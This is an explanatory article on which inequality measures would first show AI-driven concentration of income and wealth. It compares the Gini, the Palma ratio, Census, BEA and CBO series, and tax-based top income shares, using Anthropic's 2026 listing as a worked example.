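# Which inequality statistics would first reveal AI-driven concentration of returns

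## What would AI-driven concentration of returns look like in economic data?

Concentration of returns means that a rising share of the income or wealth AI generates goes to a small group of people. That group might be the shareholders of AI companies, the owners of chips and data centers, or a few thousand engineers with stock options. No statistical agency publishes a figure for this, but agencies and researchers publish older measures designed for other purposes. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across a whole population, from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). The Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. Top shares give the percentage of all income or wealth that goes to a particular group, such as the richest 0.01%. Measures for companies or the whole economy include the labor share (the part of income that workers receive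 as wages and benefits), profits, returns on capital, and how much a few firms dominate a market. A gain from AI can change one of these measures within a day, another only years later, and some hardly at all.

### Income, wealth and who owns the capital

Income is the money a person receives over a period, and wealth is the value of what they own, minus debts, on a given date. Someone whose shares rise by $10 million is $10 million wealthier, but the US income tax generally ignores the gain while it is unrealized. The gain is realized, and appears on a tax return, when the owner sells the shares. The national accounts, which produce the GDP figures, count neither realized nor unrealized gains as income, because a higher price for an existing share is not new production.

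Economists can split income between labor and capital, where the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets as profit, interest and rent. They can also measure the personal distribution, which is how income or wealth is divided among people or households, whatever its source. A retired nurse with a pension fund lives partly on capital income. An AI researcher's $5 million salary is labor income, so a raise for that researcher would increase both the labor share and inequality.

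So a rising capital share does not by itself make people more unequal. Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, worked out when it does. Owners must reinvest most of their returns, a minority must hold most of the capital, and the people with large capital incomes must also be the people with large total incomes. In symbols, each unit of income share that moves from labor to capital changes the overall Gini by

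R_c G_c − R_l G_l

where G_c and G_l are the Gini coefficients of capital income and labor income taken separately, and R_c and R_l measure how closely a ranking of people by each kind of income matches their ranking by total income (1 is a perfect match). For the United States Milanovic puts G_c above 0.80 and G_l around 0.40. If both matches were perfect, a rise of five percentage points in the capital share would add about 0.02 to the Gini. If everyone owned the same amount of capital, G_c would be zero and the same rise would *lower* the Gini by about 0.02.

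Historical evidence on the link between capital's share of income and top income shares is mixed. Milanovic cites one study of fifteen advanced economies in which a higher capital share usually went with a higher top 1% share, and another of 43 countries in which the effect was negligible and rising concentration of wages was the main factor. A plausible reason, given in *Capital Shares and Income Inequality*, is that the link depends on technology, the structure of personal incomes and institutions, all of which change.

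AI may tighten the link. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect ownership of AI services to be more unequal than ownership of capital in general, which is in turn more unequal than the distribution of skills. Each person has only one brain, which limits how concentrated skills can become, but training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of companies can compete.

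### One dollar, from the customer to the statistic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides real figures for most of this path because it published its accounts in October 2026 and listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19. Suppose a business pays a dollar for Claude. The dollar may pass through another company's systems before reaching Anthropic, since nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Payment records and business surveys could pick up the spending at this point, but they would not show who gains.

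Whether reported profits reveal AI-driven concentration of returns depends on which measure of profit is used. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $693 million, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, and its spending on computing became revenue for other companies. Excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, it made a profit of 10 cents per dollar of revenue. Its operations generated 24 cents of cash per dollar. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, almost five dollars per dollar of revenue, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because the convertible notes it had issued had risen in value. A very large gain for investors therefore appeared in the company's accounts as a loss.

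Dividend data will not show the return to Anthropic's owners because the company will pay no dividends, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. For now, that return comes through the share price, which was hard to observe until November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the shares had no earlier public market, so outsiders had to rely on occasional deals, such as the employee share sale that Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described in February. After the listing, the price was available continuously during trading hours. The company sold shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17.

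Anthropic staff held around 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, valued these holdings at more than $270 billion at the closing price. Nearly all of this was a paper gain, since a gain in the share price is realized only when the shares are sold. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

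The gains appeared next in tax data, sooner than might be expected. On December 3, two weeks after the listing, California's Legislative Analyst's Office attributed about $1 billion of personal income tax to it, mostly on employees' stock pay. This figure comes from DoNews' *Anthropic IPO为加州带来10亿美元税收*, a machine-written brief, so it deserves some caution. At the state's top rate of roughly 13%, $1 billion of tax implies less than $8 billion of taxable income, or about 3% of the staff's gain. Stanciuc (2026) had predicted months earlier that the revenue would be small, in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*. Many share awards now become taxable as employees earn them, at the lower valuations of earlier years. Some staff had already sold shares in private deals. Rich holders can also borrow against their shares instead of selling them, which gives them cash but no taxable income.

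A sale in November 2026 goes on a tax return due in April 2027, or in October with an extension. Tabulations of those returns, and the top income shares that researchers build from them, come later still.

| Step | Where it could first appear | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Customer spending | Payment records, business surveys | Days to weeks |
| Company revenue | Quarterly reports; leaks if the company is private | Weeks |
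| Profit or reinvestment | Company accounts, then national profit figures and the labor share | Weeks to months |
| Share price | Stock exchange, billionaire lists, then quarterly wealth shares | A day, then months |
| Employee share awards | Listing documents, annual reports | Irregular |
| Sale of shares | Reports of insiders' sales, state tax withholding | Days to weeks |
| Tax return | Tax agencies' tabulations | A year or more |
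| Inequality statistic | Top income shares | Years |

### Routes to concentration

AI could concentrate income by replacing workers, since wages reach most households and large capital incomes reach few. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025 by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, extends this argument to full automation. They start from the standard view that labor and capital have so far complemented each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate equipment, the return on each additional piece falls and wages rise. In their account, this is why the capital share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. If machines could do every job, they argue, additional machines would no longer need workers to operate them, so returns would hold up however much capital accumulated and the capital share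 would head toward 100%.

At that point the distribution of income matches the distribution of ownership. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth had the same composition, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which gains little from automation. The richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded stock, while the bottom half own 1%. Even with equal saving rates and returns, Trammell and Patel picture an income Gini of about 0.95, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63. Because the rich save more and earn higher returns, the figure would keep rising.

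Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied in January that a rising capital share is a long way from a 100% share. The extreme case needs one of two things. Either machines substitute perfectly for people in every single task, or capital grows without limit, which requires the return on the next machine to exceed depreciation plus whatever savers demand for waiting, at every level of accumulation, forever. Rapid AI progress makes this harder, because it turns last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the hurdle is 33%. Albrecht finds a middle path quite possible, with the capital share climbing to 50%, 60% or 70% and stopping there. He also attacks the essay's remedy, a global progressive tax on capital: savers who expect lower returns will build less capital, and wages will suffer. (A different complaint, from Mowshowitz,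 in *Dos Capital*, is that the essay silently assumes humans remain the main owners of capital.)

This disagreement matters less for early warning, because both sides expect the capital share to rise as substitution gets easier, and the first years of a rise to 70% would look much like the first years of a rise to 100%. A larger problem is that Albrecht uses the capital share as a stand-in for inequality, which he concedes is a big assumption. Under Milanovic's formula, the capital share cannot establish whether inequality is rising without data on who owns the capital. It is also unclear whether AI has started to raise the capital share in this way. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether job displacement is visible in aggregate data.

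Income can also concentrate without mass displacement if a few firms keep high profits. The model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) implies that an AI monopolist would raise the price and restrict supply. It would hire fewer of the people who build AI and displace fewer of the workers AI can replace, so wage gaps would be narrower than under competition while the monopolist collected the profit. An analyst who looked only at wages would mistake this for lower inequality.

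Unequal access to the best investments acts more slowly, by making some fortunes grow faster than others. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small savers mostly cannot invest in such firms during their fastest growth. A stock market listing eases this restriction, but late. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expected index funds and 401(k) retirement plans to bring ordinary savers in over time.

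Returns can also concentrate in very high pay. In Jackson and Kanik's competitive case, the wages of people essential to building AI grow faster than GDP, the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall, and other workers' wages keep pace with GDP. The wage ratio between the top and bottom groups depends only on how productive AI is, so training more engineers would not reduce it. As an extreme example, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average Anthropic employee's expected worth at over $40 million and counted at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. Much of this wealth began as compensation for work. To the extent that official statistics record it as wages, it holds up the labor share even as income concentrates.

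### How the gains could spread instead

Early studies of AI at work suggested that it could narrow wage gaps. *AI's impact on income inequality in the US* (Manning, 2024) reviewed experiments with lawyers, programmers, consultants, writers and customer service agents in which the least skilled or least experienced gained most. In one firm's customer support, AI raised productivity by 14% on average and by much more for novices. If pay follows productivity, such gains would raise pay at the bottom of each occupation.

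Manning's doubt that the result would carry over to the whole economy is reasonable. Apart from customer service, the occupations studied were already well paid, and a tool that helps novices may replace them once it improves. Estimates across all US jobs suggested that the potential gains were highest for jobs paying around $90,000 a year and stayed high above that. But these estimates compared job descriptions with AI capabilities and did not measure anyone's pay, so the question was still open in 2024.

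Competition could also pass the gains to customers. Trammell and Patel themselves note that the developers of a new technology have seldom kept most of the profit it created. Railroads, for example, enriched the people who shipped goods more than the track owners. In the data, AI use would grow fast while margins stayed thin and share prices disappointed, and customers would benefit through lower prices. Today's low prices are weak evidence of this, however. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low to grow quickly and may raise them later.

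### Four tests for an early indicator

*Speed* is how soon a statistic can show a change. It depends on the publication lag, the time between the end of the period measured and the first published figure, and on how early the measured event occurs in the sequence from revenue to tax return. For example, tax return data would miss unrealized gains even if the tax agency published the data instantly.

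*Sensitivity to the very top* matters because the groups that would receive most of the AI returns are small. Anthropic, for example, had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. A figure for the richest 10% of US households combines them with about 13 million other households, so a single fortune can double without much effect on the total.

*Reliability* covers both noise and revision. Economists call a statistic as it stood on a given publication date a vintage, and a first vintage gives poor warning if later data reverse it. Quickly published estimates can be very rough. Cameron put the staff's holdings at $270 billion. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put them at $232 billion, and four days later Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put them at $430 billion.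 Divided among 5,300 people, the lowest estimate comes to $44 million each and the highest to $81 million. Different share prices, and different decisions about whether to count founders and former staff, may explain some of the gap.

*Attribution* means showing that AI caused the change. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites earlier work that traced much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and to firms' markups over cost, neither of which requires AI. Even the share price of a company that sells only AI is ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, but Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron interviewed, noted that the average US listing rises by about as much.

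## Can the Gini coefficient or the Palma ratio detect gains at the very top?

Neither the Gini coefficient nor the Palma ratio is a good early indicator of gains for a few thousand AI shareholders and engineers. The formulas give little or no weight to transfers among the richest people, and the survey behind the main US figures reaches few of those people and leaves out capital gains. The Gini is much better at detecting losses of pay or work among ordinary households.

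### A town of twenty people

To calculate the Gini, take the income gap between every pair of people, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean income. For n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ and mean μ,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Imagine a town where eight people earn $20,000, ten earn $50,000 and two earn $170,000. Their total income is $1 million and the mean is $50,000. The income gaps between all pairs of people add up to $7.2 million, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is 14.4 million / (2 × 400 × 50,000) = 0.36. The two richest people (the top 10%) have 34% of the income and the poorest eight (the bottom 40%) have 16%, so the Palma ratio is 34/16, or 2.13.

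| Change in the town | Gini | Palma ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.360 | 2.13 |
| One of the two richest gains $100,000 and the other loses it | 0.370 | 2.13 |
| One of the two richest gains $100,000 and the ten middle earners lose $10,000 each | 0.425 | 2.75 |
| Five of the ten middle earners fall to $20,000 | 0.415 | 2.13 |

When $100,000 moves from one of the two richest people to the other, the recipient's share of the town's income rises from 17% to 27%. The Gini rises by only 0.01, and the Palma ratio does not change because the richest 10% still have 34% of the income.

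For the same reason, the US Palma ratio would not change if income moved from the rest of the top 10% to the top 0.01%. AI could plausibly cause this. A household enters the top 10% at about $261,300 a year (Contreras, 2026, *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*), which two programmers or lawyers can earn together. If AI cut their pay and the savings went to the owners of AI companies, the ratio would not change. It does rise when a gain at the top comes from everyone else. If a tiny group in a country with the same income shares as the town raised its share from 5% to 7%, and all other incomes shrank in proportion, the Palma ratio would rise from 2.13 to 2.26.

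The Palma ratio leaves out the middle of the distribution because of a finding by the Chilean economist José Gabriel Palma, whose work inspired it. Comparing countries, Palma found that the people between the poorest 40% and the richest 10% received about half of national income almost everywhere. Countries differed mainly in how the rich and the poor split the other half.

That pattern comes from past data, and AI could break it by displacing middle-income workers. If five of the town's middle earners fall to $20,000, the middle half's share drops from 50% to 41%. The Palma ratio stays at 2.13, because the poorest eight people still earn $20,000 each and the richest two still earn $170,000 each. It would rise only if the displaced workers ended up poorer than the existing poor or pushed down the existing poor's wages. Anyone using the Palma ratio to monitor AI would need to track the middle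 half's share as well.

### Why the Gini responds weakly

The British economist Anthony Atkinson used a simple approximation for the effect of a very small, very rich group. If the group receives a share S of all income and has a negligible number of members,

G = S + (1 − S)G*

where G* is the Gini among everyone else. The formula follows from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of income going to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of people. The Gini is 1 minus twice the area under this curve. A tiny group with share S at the top shrinks the rest of the curve by a factor of (1 − S), so 1 − G = (1 − S)(1 − G*), which rearranges to Atkinson's formula.

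Suppose G* is 0.50 and S rises from 5% to 7%. The Gini then rises only from 0.525 to 0.535, even though the shift in income is very large. About 130 million US households with a median income of $87,460 have a combined income of more than $11 trillion, so two percentage points would be over $220 billion a year.

Each percentage point that the group gains adds 0.01 × (1 − G*) to the Gini, so the Gini responds even less when everyone else is already very unequal. Growiec and colleagues, citing Trammell and Patel, put the Gini for ownership of publicly traded US stock above 0.9. At that level, the same two-point gain would add about 0.002. Growiec and colleagues expect the Gini, top shares and other inequality measures to move broadly in parallel as AI develops, but they allow for important discrepancies. Gains confined to a tiny group would produce such a discrepancy between the Gini and top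 shares.

All of this assumes the data include the group. If a survey includes no one from the group, the published Gini is G*, which is 0.50 before and after the gain.

### What household surveys lose

The US Census Bureau bases the main US Gini on a survey each spring, in which about 60,000 households report their income for the previous year. A representative sample of that size would include about six households from the top 0.01%, and two or three with a member on Anthropic's staff of 5,300. But rich people are more likely than others to refuse to take part, and those who answer tend to underreport their investment income.

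The bureau also caps the amounts it records. For the 1993 figures, it raised its cap on earnings from a person's main job from $299,999 to $999,999 and replaced paper forms with computers. The Gini rose from 0.433 in 1992 to 0.454 in 1993, the largest one-year rise in the Census series, which goes back to 1967 and is republished by the St. Louis Fed as *Income Gini Ratio for Households by Race of Householder, All Races*. Some of this apparent rise in inequality came from the changes in method. Even under the higher cap, an engineer whose pay went from $1 million to $5 million would have appeared to get no raise.

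The Census Bureau's definition of income also excludes capital gains, realized or unrealized. *Income in the United States: 2024* uses "money income", which is income before tax and without benefits in kind. It includes interest, dividends and rent. An early investor in Anthropic could therefore sell a billion dollars of shares, and the sale would not raise the Census Gini. Share awards that count as pay could appear as earnings if respondents reported them.

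### The newest Census figures

The Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* (2026) covers 2025 and came out on September 15, 2026, eight and a half months after the year ended. On the same schedule, income from Anthropic's November 2026 listing would enter the figures in September 2027.

In the new data, the top fifth of households received 52.4% of household income and the bottom fifth 3%, Contreras reports. Income at the 90th percentile rose 1.7% after inflation, while income at the 10th percentile, about $20,010, did not change significantly. Rugaber (2026) reports in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* that the ratio between the two rose from 12.7 to a little over 13, still below the record of 13.5 in 2021.

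Rugaber describes the 90/10 ratio as what the top tenth earn compared with the poorest. But the 90th percentile is only the lower edge of the top tenth, so a household's income could rise from $300,000 to $300 million without changing the ratio. The after-tax version has the same problem. The Census Bureau's *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* (2025) reports that it rose from 8.6 in 2009 to 9.9 in 2024. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Harmful 2025 Republican Reconciliation Law Left Millions of Children out* (2026) puts it at 10.01 in 2025, the widest gap in 17 years of data. Readers could easily mistake such a record during an AI boom for evidence of gains at the very top.

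The Gini peaked at 0.494 in 2021, fell to 0.488 in 2022 and 0.485 in 2023, then returned to 0.488 in 2024. The Census Bureau (2025) found that the 2024 rise of 0.003 was not statistically significant. The Census Bureau (2023) called the 2022 fall of 0.006 the first decline since 2007. The Gini had also dipped by 0.003 in 2018 and 0.002 in 2019, so the bureau evidently did not count changes of that size. The margin of error for a year-to-year change therefore seems to lie between about 0.003 and 0.006.

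By Atkinson's formula, with G* at 0.50, a tiny group's share of all household income would have to rise by between 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points in a single year to change the Gini significantly. Even the lower figure is well over $60 billion, and the survey would have to record all of it. The Anthropic staff's taxable income from the listing is under $8 billion, which would raise the Gini by less than 0.0004 if the survey captured every dollar.

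### Faster and fuller alternatives

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, publishes a quicker estimate. Its 2025 figures came out on June 16, 2026, three months before the Census report. They are a nowcast, an estimate based on data available before the full data exist. The think tank Equitable Growth (2026) noted that income grew 1.5% after inflation for the poorest fifth of households and 2.1% overall. But the richest group in the nowcast is also a fifth of households, about 26 million, which is far too broad to isolate the owners of AI companies.

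BEA's fuller data for 2024 include the income share of the richest 10%, which is the numerator of the Palma ratio. That share was the highest since 2000, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*. The think tank attributes this to the group's large holdings of financial assets and private businesses, which can raise its share even while other households' wages are growing. This is consistent with AI-driven concentration, but equally consistent with any boom in profits or asset income.

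The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, adds tax data to the survey. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) counts realized capital gains and shows the top 0.01% separately. That group's average income after transfers and taxes grew more than sevenfold between 1979 and 2022. The top 1%'s share of income before means-tested benefits and federal taxes doubled, from 9% to 18%. With G* fixed at 0.50, Atkinson's formula implies that this doubling would add only about 0.045 to the Gini over 43 years. (The top 1% is a little large for the approximation, so this is a rough figure.)

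| Series | Newest year covered | Delay after the year ended | Capital gains included | Smallest top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEA nowcast | 2025 | 5½ months | None | Richest 20% |
| Census Bureau survey | 2025 | 8½ months | None | Richest 5% |
| CBO | 2022 | 3 years | Realized only | Richest 0.01% |

If the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) keeps to this schedule, its figures for 2026 will arrive around January 2030. Including realized gains also makes the series volatile, because owners choose when to sell. The CBO found that inequality fell in 2022, largely because realized gains had dropped from a record high in 2021. Heavy selling of AI shares could likewise cause the CBO's Gini coefficient to rise one year and fall back the next, years after the shares gained their value. Top income shares calculated from tax returns have the same problem.

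### A Gini-based alarm for AI

*GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes an annual index that could warn regulators when automation is not benefiting most people. The index multiplies GDP per head by (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient, divides by consumer prices and compares the result with its 2010 value. All the inputs are public, so anyone can check the calculation.

Like the Gini, the index responds weakly to gains at the very top. Economic growth can also hide those gains, because the index multiplies GDP per head by (1 − G). If a tiny group's gain raises the Gini from 0.525 to 0.535, (1 − G) falls by 2.1%, and growth of about 2% in GDP per head would offset that fall.

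Inflation also distorts the index. The GDP figures are already adjusted for inflation, but Kandasamy divides them by consumer prices again, on the grounds that the two price measures cover different goods. That would justify replacing one adjustment with the other, not applying both. In the paper's data, the US Gini rose from 0.400 to 0.418 between 2010 and 2024, which lowers the index by 3%. The 24.6% rise in US consumer prices between January 2019 and March 2026 lowers it by about 20%. The gap Kandasamy finds between the index and GDP, which widened after 2022 as AI investment accelerated, is therefore probably mostly due to the extra inflation adjustment. Kandasamy does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

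### Broad losses lower down

The Gini is much better at detecting widespread losses of wages or jobs. Suppose that in a country with the town's income distribution, one person in forty fell from $50,000 to $20,000. The Gini would rise by about 0.008, a larger change than the decline the Census Bureau reported for 2022. A survey of 60,000 households would also include well over a thousand of the people affected, and their incomes would be far below any cap.

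The Census measure of income counts unemployment insurance and Social Security but leaves out food aid and Medicaid, Rugaber explains. A laid-off worker's unemployment benefits would therefore reduce the rise in the Gini, but a cut to the same worker's food aid would not affect it.

Whether the Gini rises or falls depends on who loses income. The Census Bureau found that the pre-tax Gini fell in 2022 because real incomes dropped in the middle and at the top, while after-tax inequality rose, partly because pandemic payments had expired. If AI mainly reduced the pay of well-paid professionals, the Gini could fall again. Because the survey omits owners' capital gains, the official figures could show inequality falling in a year when AI was concentrating returns.

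## How late do top income shares arrive, and what do tax data miss?

Tax returns cover people whom household surveys miss, so researchers can use them to calculate the income share of the richest 0.01%. However, detailed tax tables come out two to three years after the year they describe, and they omit unrealized gains. Faster estimates exist, but for capital income at the very top, they mostly reuse an older distribution instead of measuring the current one.

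### Building a top 0.01% share

Researchers rank tax units (single adults or married couples) by income. Americans filed 153.8 million returns for 2022, according to Tax Foundation's *Latest federal income tax data*, so the top 0.01% contains about 15,400 returns. Some researchers instead split each couple's income equally and rank individual adults, which puts about 24,000 people in the top 0.01%, according to Equitable Growth's *Defining top wealth and income thresholds for U.S. tax policy design* (2026). Either way, Anthropic's 5,300 employees could make up a large part of the group in a year when most of them sold shares.

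The longest-running US series, by the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, uses only income that appears on tax returns. They use Census population counts to include people who did not file, and this enlarges each percentile group and lowers the income needed to enter it. They publish one version with realized capital gains and one without. In 2022 the threshold for the top 0.1% was $2.3 million excluding gains and $2.9 million including them.

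Top income shares that include capital gains are volatile, like the CBO's figures. In IRS data, the top 1%'s share of reported income fell from 26.3% in 2021 to 22.4% in 2022, according to the Tax Foundation. A swing of almost four points could easily hide a one-point effect from AI.

Tax returns also cover a shrinking part of the economy. Saez and Zucman, in *The Rise of Income and Wealth Inequality in America*, put reported income at 70% of national income in the late 1970s and about 60% in 2018. The rest includes profits that companies keep, earnings inside pension funds, business income that tax law exempts and income that people hide. Researchers who want a share of *national* income have to assign all of this to someone. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, give the arithmetic. Suppose the top group receives a share *a* of reported income Y,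 and researchers add an untaxed component S, of which a fraction *s* goes to the top group. Then

new share = a × Y/(Y + S) + s × S/(Y + S)

The addition raises the top share only if *s* is larger than *a*. The top 1%'s estimated share of pretax national income by this method was 19.0% in 2019, and the series now runs to 2024.

A top income share measures the income of whoever is in the top group that year, and the group's membership changes. Equitable Growth cites research by David Splinter and Jeff Larrimore in which 49% of the top 0.1% in 2021 had left that group a year later. If employees of AI companies sell stock and enter the top 0.01% for a single year, the group's share rises only to the extent that they earn more than the people they displace.

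### From the end of the year to a published table

High-income households commonly extend their filing deadline from April to October 15, according to USAFacts' *Improving the Timeliness, Accessibility, and Usefulness of Tax Data* (2026), so the returns that matter most for measuring top income shares arrive last.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) produces quick tables from the returns it has processed by late May, mid-July and mid-November. The late-May tables leave out everyone who asked for an extension, as the IRS's *Filing season statistics* explains, and the mid-July tables come too early to include most of them. The mid-November tables are the first that could include people who file in October. The IRS release schedule for the rest of 2026 does not list the mid-November tables for tax year 2025.

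More detailed data take much longer to appear. The IRS's *SOI Bulletin* (2026) did not carry the agency's study of high-income returns for 2022 until its spring 2026 issue.

| Data | Newest tax year | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-May and mid-July tables | 2025 | Scheduled for November 13, 2026 | IRS |
| Partnership tables | 2024 | Scheduled for December 17, 2026 | IRS |
| Individual income by ZIP code | 2023 | Scheduled for October 28, 2026 | IRS |
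| Confidential sample for government economists | 2023 | As of May 2026 | Equitable Growth |
| Piketty-Saez top shares | 2022 | As of May 2026 | Equitable Growth |
| Public file of individual returns | 2015 | As of May 2026 | Equitable Growth |

The public file would be little help here even if it were current, because the IRS merges the highest-income taxpayers into a single record to protect their privacy.

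The Piketty-Saez series still had no figure for 2023 in May 2026, almost two and a half years after 2023 ended. With the same delay, it would still have no figure for 2026, the year of Anthropic's listing, in May 2029.

Part of the delay comes from old technology. USAFacts found that IRS statisticians extract data by hand from an internal warehouse, then correct errors and fill in missing returns before they publish. The IRS also has fewer people to do the work. Its workforce shrank by 27% during 2025, from over 102,000 to about 74,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *Treasury optimistic about tax season despite concerns over delays*. Those figures cover the whole agency, but its statistics division has also suspended a joint research program for lack of resources, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Losing The SOI Joint Statistical Research Program Would Harm Tax Administration*. The IRS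 had scheduled wage tables for 2021, 2022 and 2023 for release on the same day in October 2026, which suggests a backlog. It calls its dates tentative and plans to review the full-year calendar once Congress restores its funding.

### A founder who gains $10 billion

A founder might own 5% of an AI company and draw a salary of $1 million. If the company's value rises from $200 billion to $400 billion in one year, the founder's stake rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. But if the company pays no dividend and the founder lives on $50 million borrowed against the shares instead of selling any, the tax return shows only the $1 million salary. In 2022 that would not have been enough to enter the top 0.1%, so the founder would be left out of the group whose income share is supposed to reveal the gain.

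Series that cover national income do a little better. Piketty and colleagues assign companies' retained profits to shareholders in proportion to their estimated stockholdings. They adjust the holdings of the 400 richest Americans to match the Forbes list, which draws on insiders' mandatory disclosures. If companies as a whole retained profits worth 1% of their share value, the founder's assigned income would rise from $101 million to $201 million. Their critics Auten and Splinter assign retained profits on directly held shares three-quarters by dividends and one-quarter by realized gains, so their method would assign this founder almost none of them.

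| Definition of income | Founder's income in the year of the gain |
|---|---|
| Tax return, and the Piketty-Saez series | $1 million |
| National income, assigned by dividends and realized gains | About $1 million |
| National income, assigned by stockholdings | About $201 million |
| Consumption plus the change in net wealth | About $10 billion |

Economists call the last definition Haig-Simons income. No US tax series uses it in full, because researchers find unrealized gains hard to trace to households. The Canberra Group, an expert panel convened by the United Nations, recommends excluding even realized gains because they are volatile.

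The founder has real counterparts. Piketty and colleagues cite estimates that Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin, Warren Buffett, Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg together had claims on about $16 billion of pretax profit in 2019, or 0.1% of national income. Their companies paid no dividends that year, and the five realized negligible gains.

If the founder later sells 1% of the stake, up to $200 million of gains will appear on a tax return, even if the share price is falling by then. If the founder never sells, the heirs can treat the value at death as their purchase price, so the gain may never appear on an income tax return.

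### Profits that stay inside a business

Whether a profit reaches an individual's tax return depends on the legal form of the business. An ordinary corporation (a C-corporation) pays its own income tax, and its shareholders report only dividends and realized gains. Partnerships and S-corporations, a form for closely held companies, are pass-through businesses, which means their owners report the profit on their own returns each year, even if they leave the money in the business.

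Pass-through profit should therefore be easier to observe, but much of it is missing from taxable income. Partnerships can often deduct the cost of equipment far faster than the equipment wears out. Suppose a partnership earns $1 billion from leasing servers for AI and spends $1 billion on new ones. If it can deduct the full cost in the first year, its taxable profit is zero, although the new servers will run for years. Piketty and colleagues estimate that about half of partnership income escaped tax in 2019 because of such rules. An AI investment boom could make the equipment's owners richer while reducing their taxable income.

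The top share of reported income can also rise when businesses change their legal form, even if nobody's economic income changes. Most large private businesses were C-corporations before the Tax Reform Act of 1986, but pass-throughs became much more important afterwards. Profit that had stayed on corporate returns then began to appear on individual ones.

### Income that moves to a cheaper year

In January 2013 the top US tax rate on long-term capital gains rose from 15% to 23.8%, including a new 3.8% tax on investment income, and the top rate on ordinary income rose from 35% to 39.6%. Investors and executives knew about much of this in advance. Someone with a $100 million gain could save $8.8 million by selling in December 2012 instead of January 2013, and companies could pay dividends and bonuses early. Reported top incomes jumped in 2012 and fell back in 2013. Much of this movement came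 from changes in when people took their income, but an analyst with data for only those two years might have mistaken it for a surge in concentration followed by a reversal.

Similarly, a credible proposal to tax AI fortunes could prompt many owners to sell and push the top income share to a record, even if the amount AI earned for them had not changed.

### The dispute over how far top shares have risen

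Auten and Splinter's *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024) uses tax returns to estimate how all of national income is distributed, as Piketty, Saez and Zucman had, but finds a much smaller rise in the top 1%'s share. After taxes and transfers, that share rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019 in the Piketty-Saez-Zucman series, but from 8% to 9% in Auten and Splinter's, according to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*. Before tax, the 2019 share was 19.0% in the Piketty-Saez-Zucman series and 13.8% in Auten and Splinter's, a gap of 5.2 percentage points, up from 1.4 in 1979.

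Nobody disputes the tax returns themselves. In 2019, the income on them (without capital gains) was 58% of national income, and 17.2% of it went to the top 1%, up from 7.4% in 1979. This alone gives the top 1% about 10% of national income. To reach 19.0%, the group must receive about 21% of the income that is not on tax returns. To reach 13.8%, it must receive only about 9%. (These are rough figures, since the two teams define and rank households slightly differently.)

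Piketty and colleagues trace about three-quarters of the disagreement over the rise in top income shares since 1979 to eight choices. The choices in the last two rows affect only after-tax income.

| Component | Size, % of national income, 2019 | % to top 1%, Piketty and colleagues | % to top 1%, Auten and Splinter | Resulting gap in the top 1% share, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' excess depreciation | 2.2 | 65 | 11 | 1.2 |
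| S-corporations' exempt income | 1.7 | 56 | 28 | 0.5 |
| Tax evasion | 4.6 | 28 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Income in retirement accounts | 6.7 | 10 | 6 | 0.3 |
| C-corporations' retained profits | 3.1 | 33 | 28 | 0.2 |
| Sales taxes, excises and tariffs | 6.6 | 19 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Government services | 15.7 | 15 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Government deficit | 3.6 | 15 | 18 | 0.1 |

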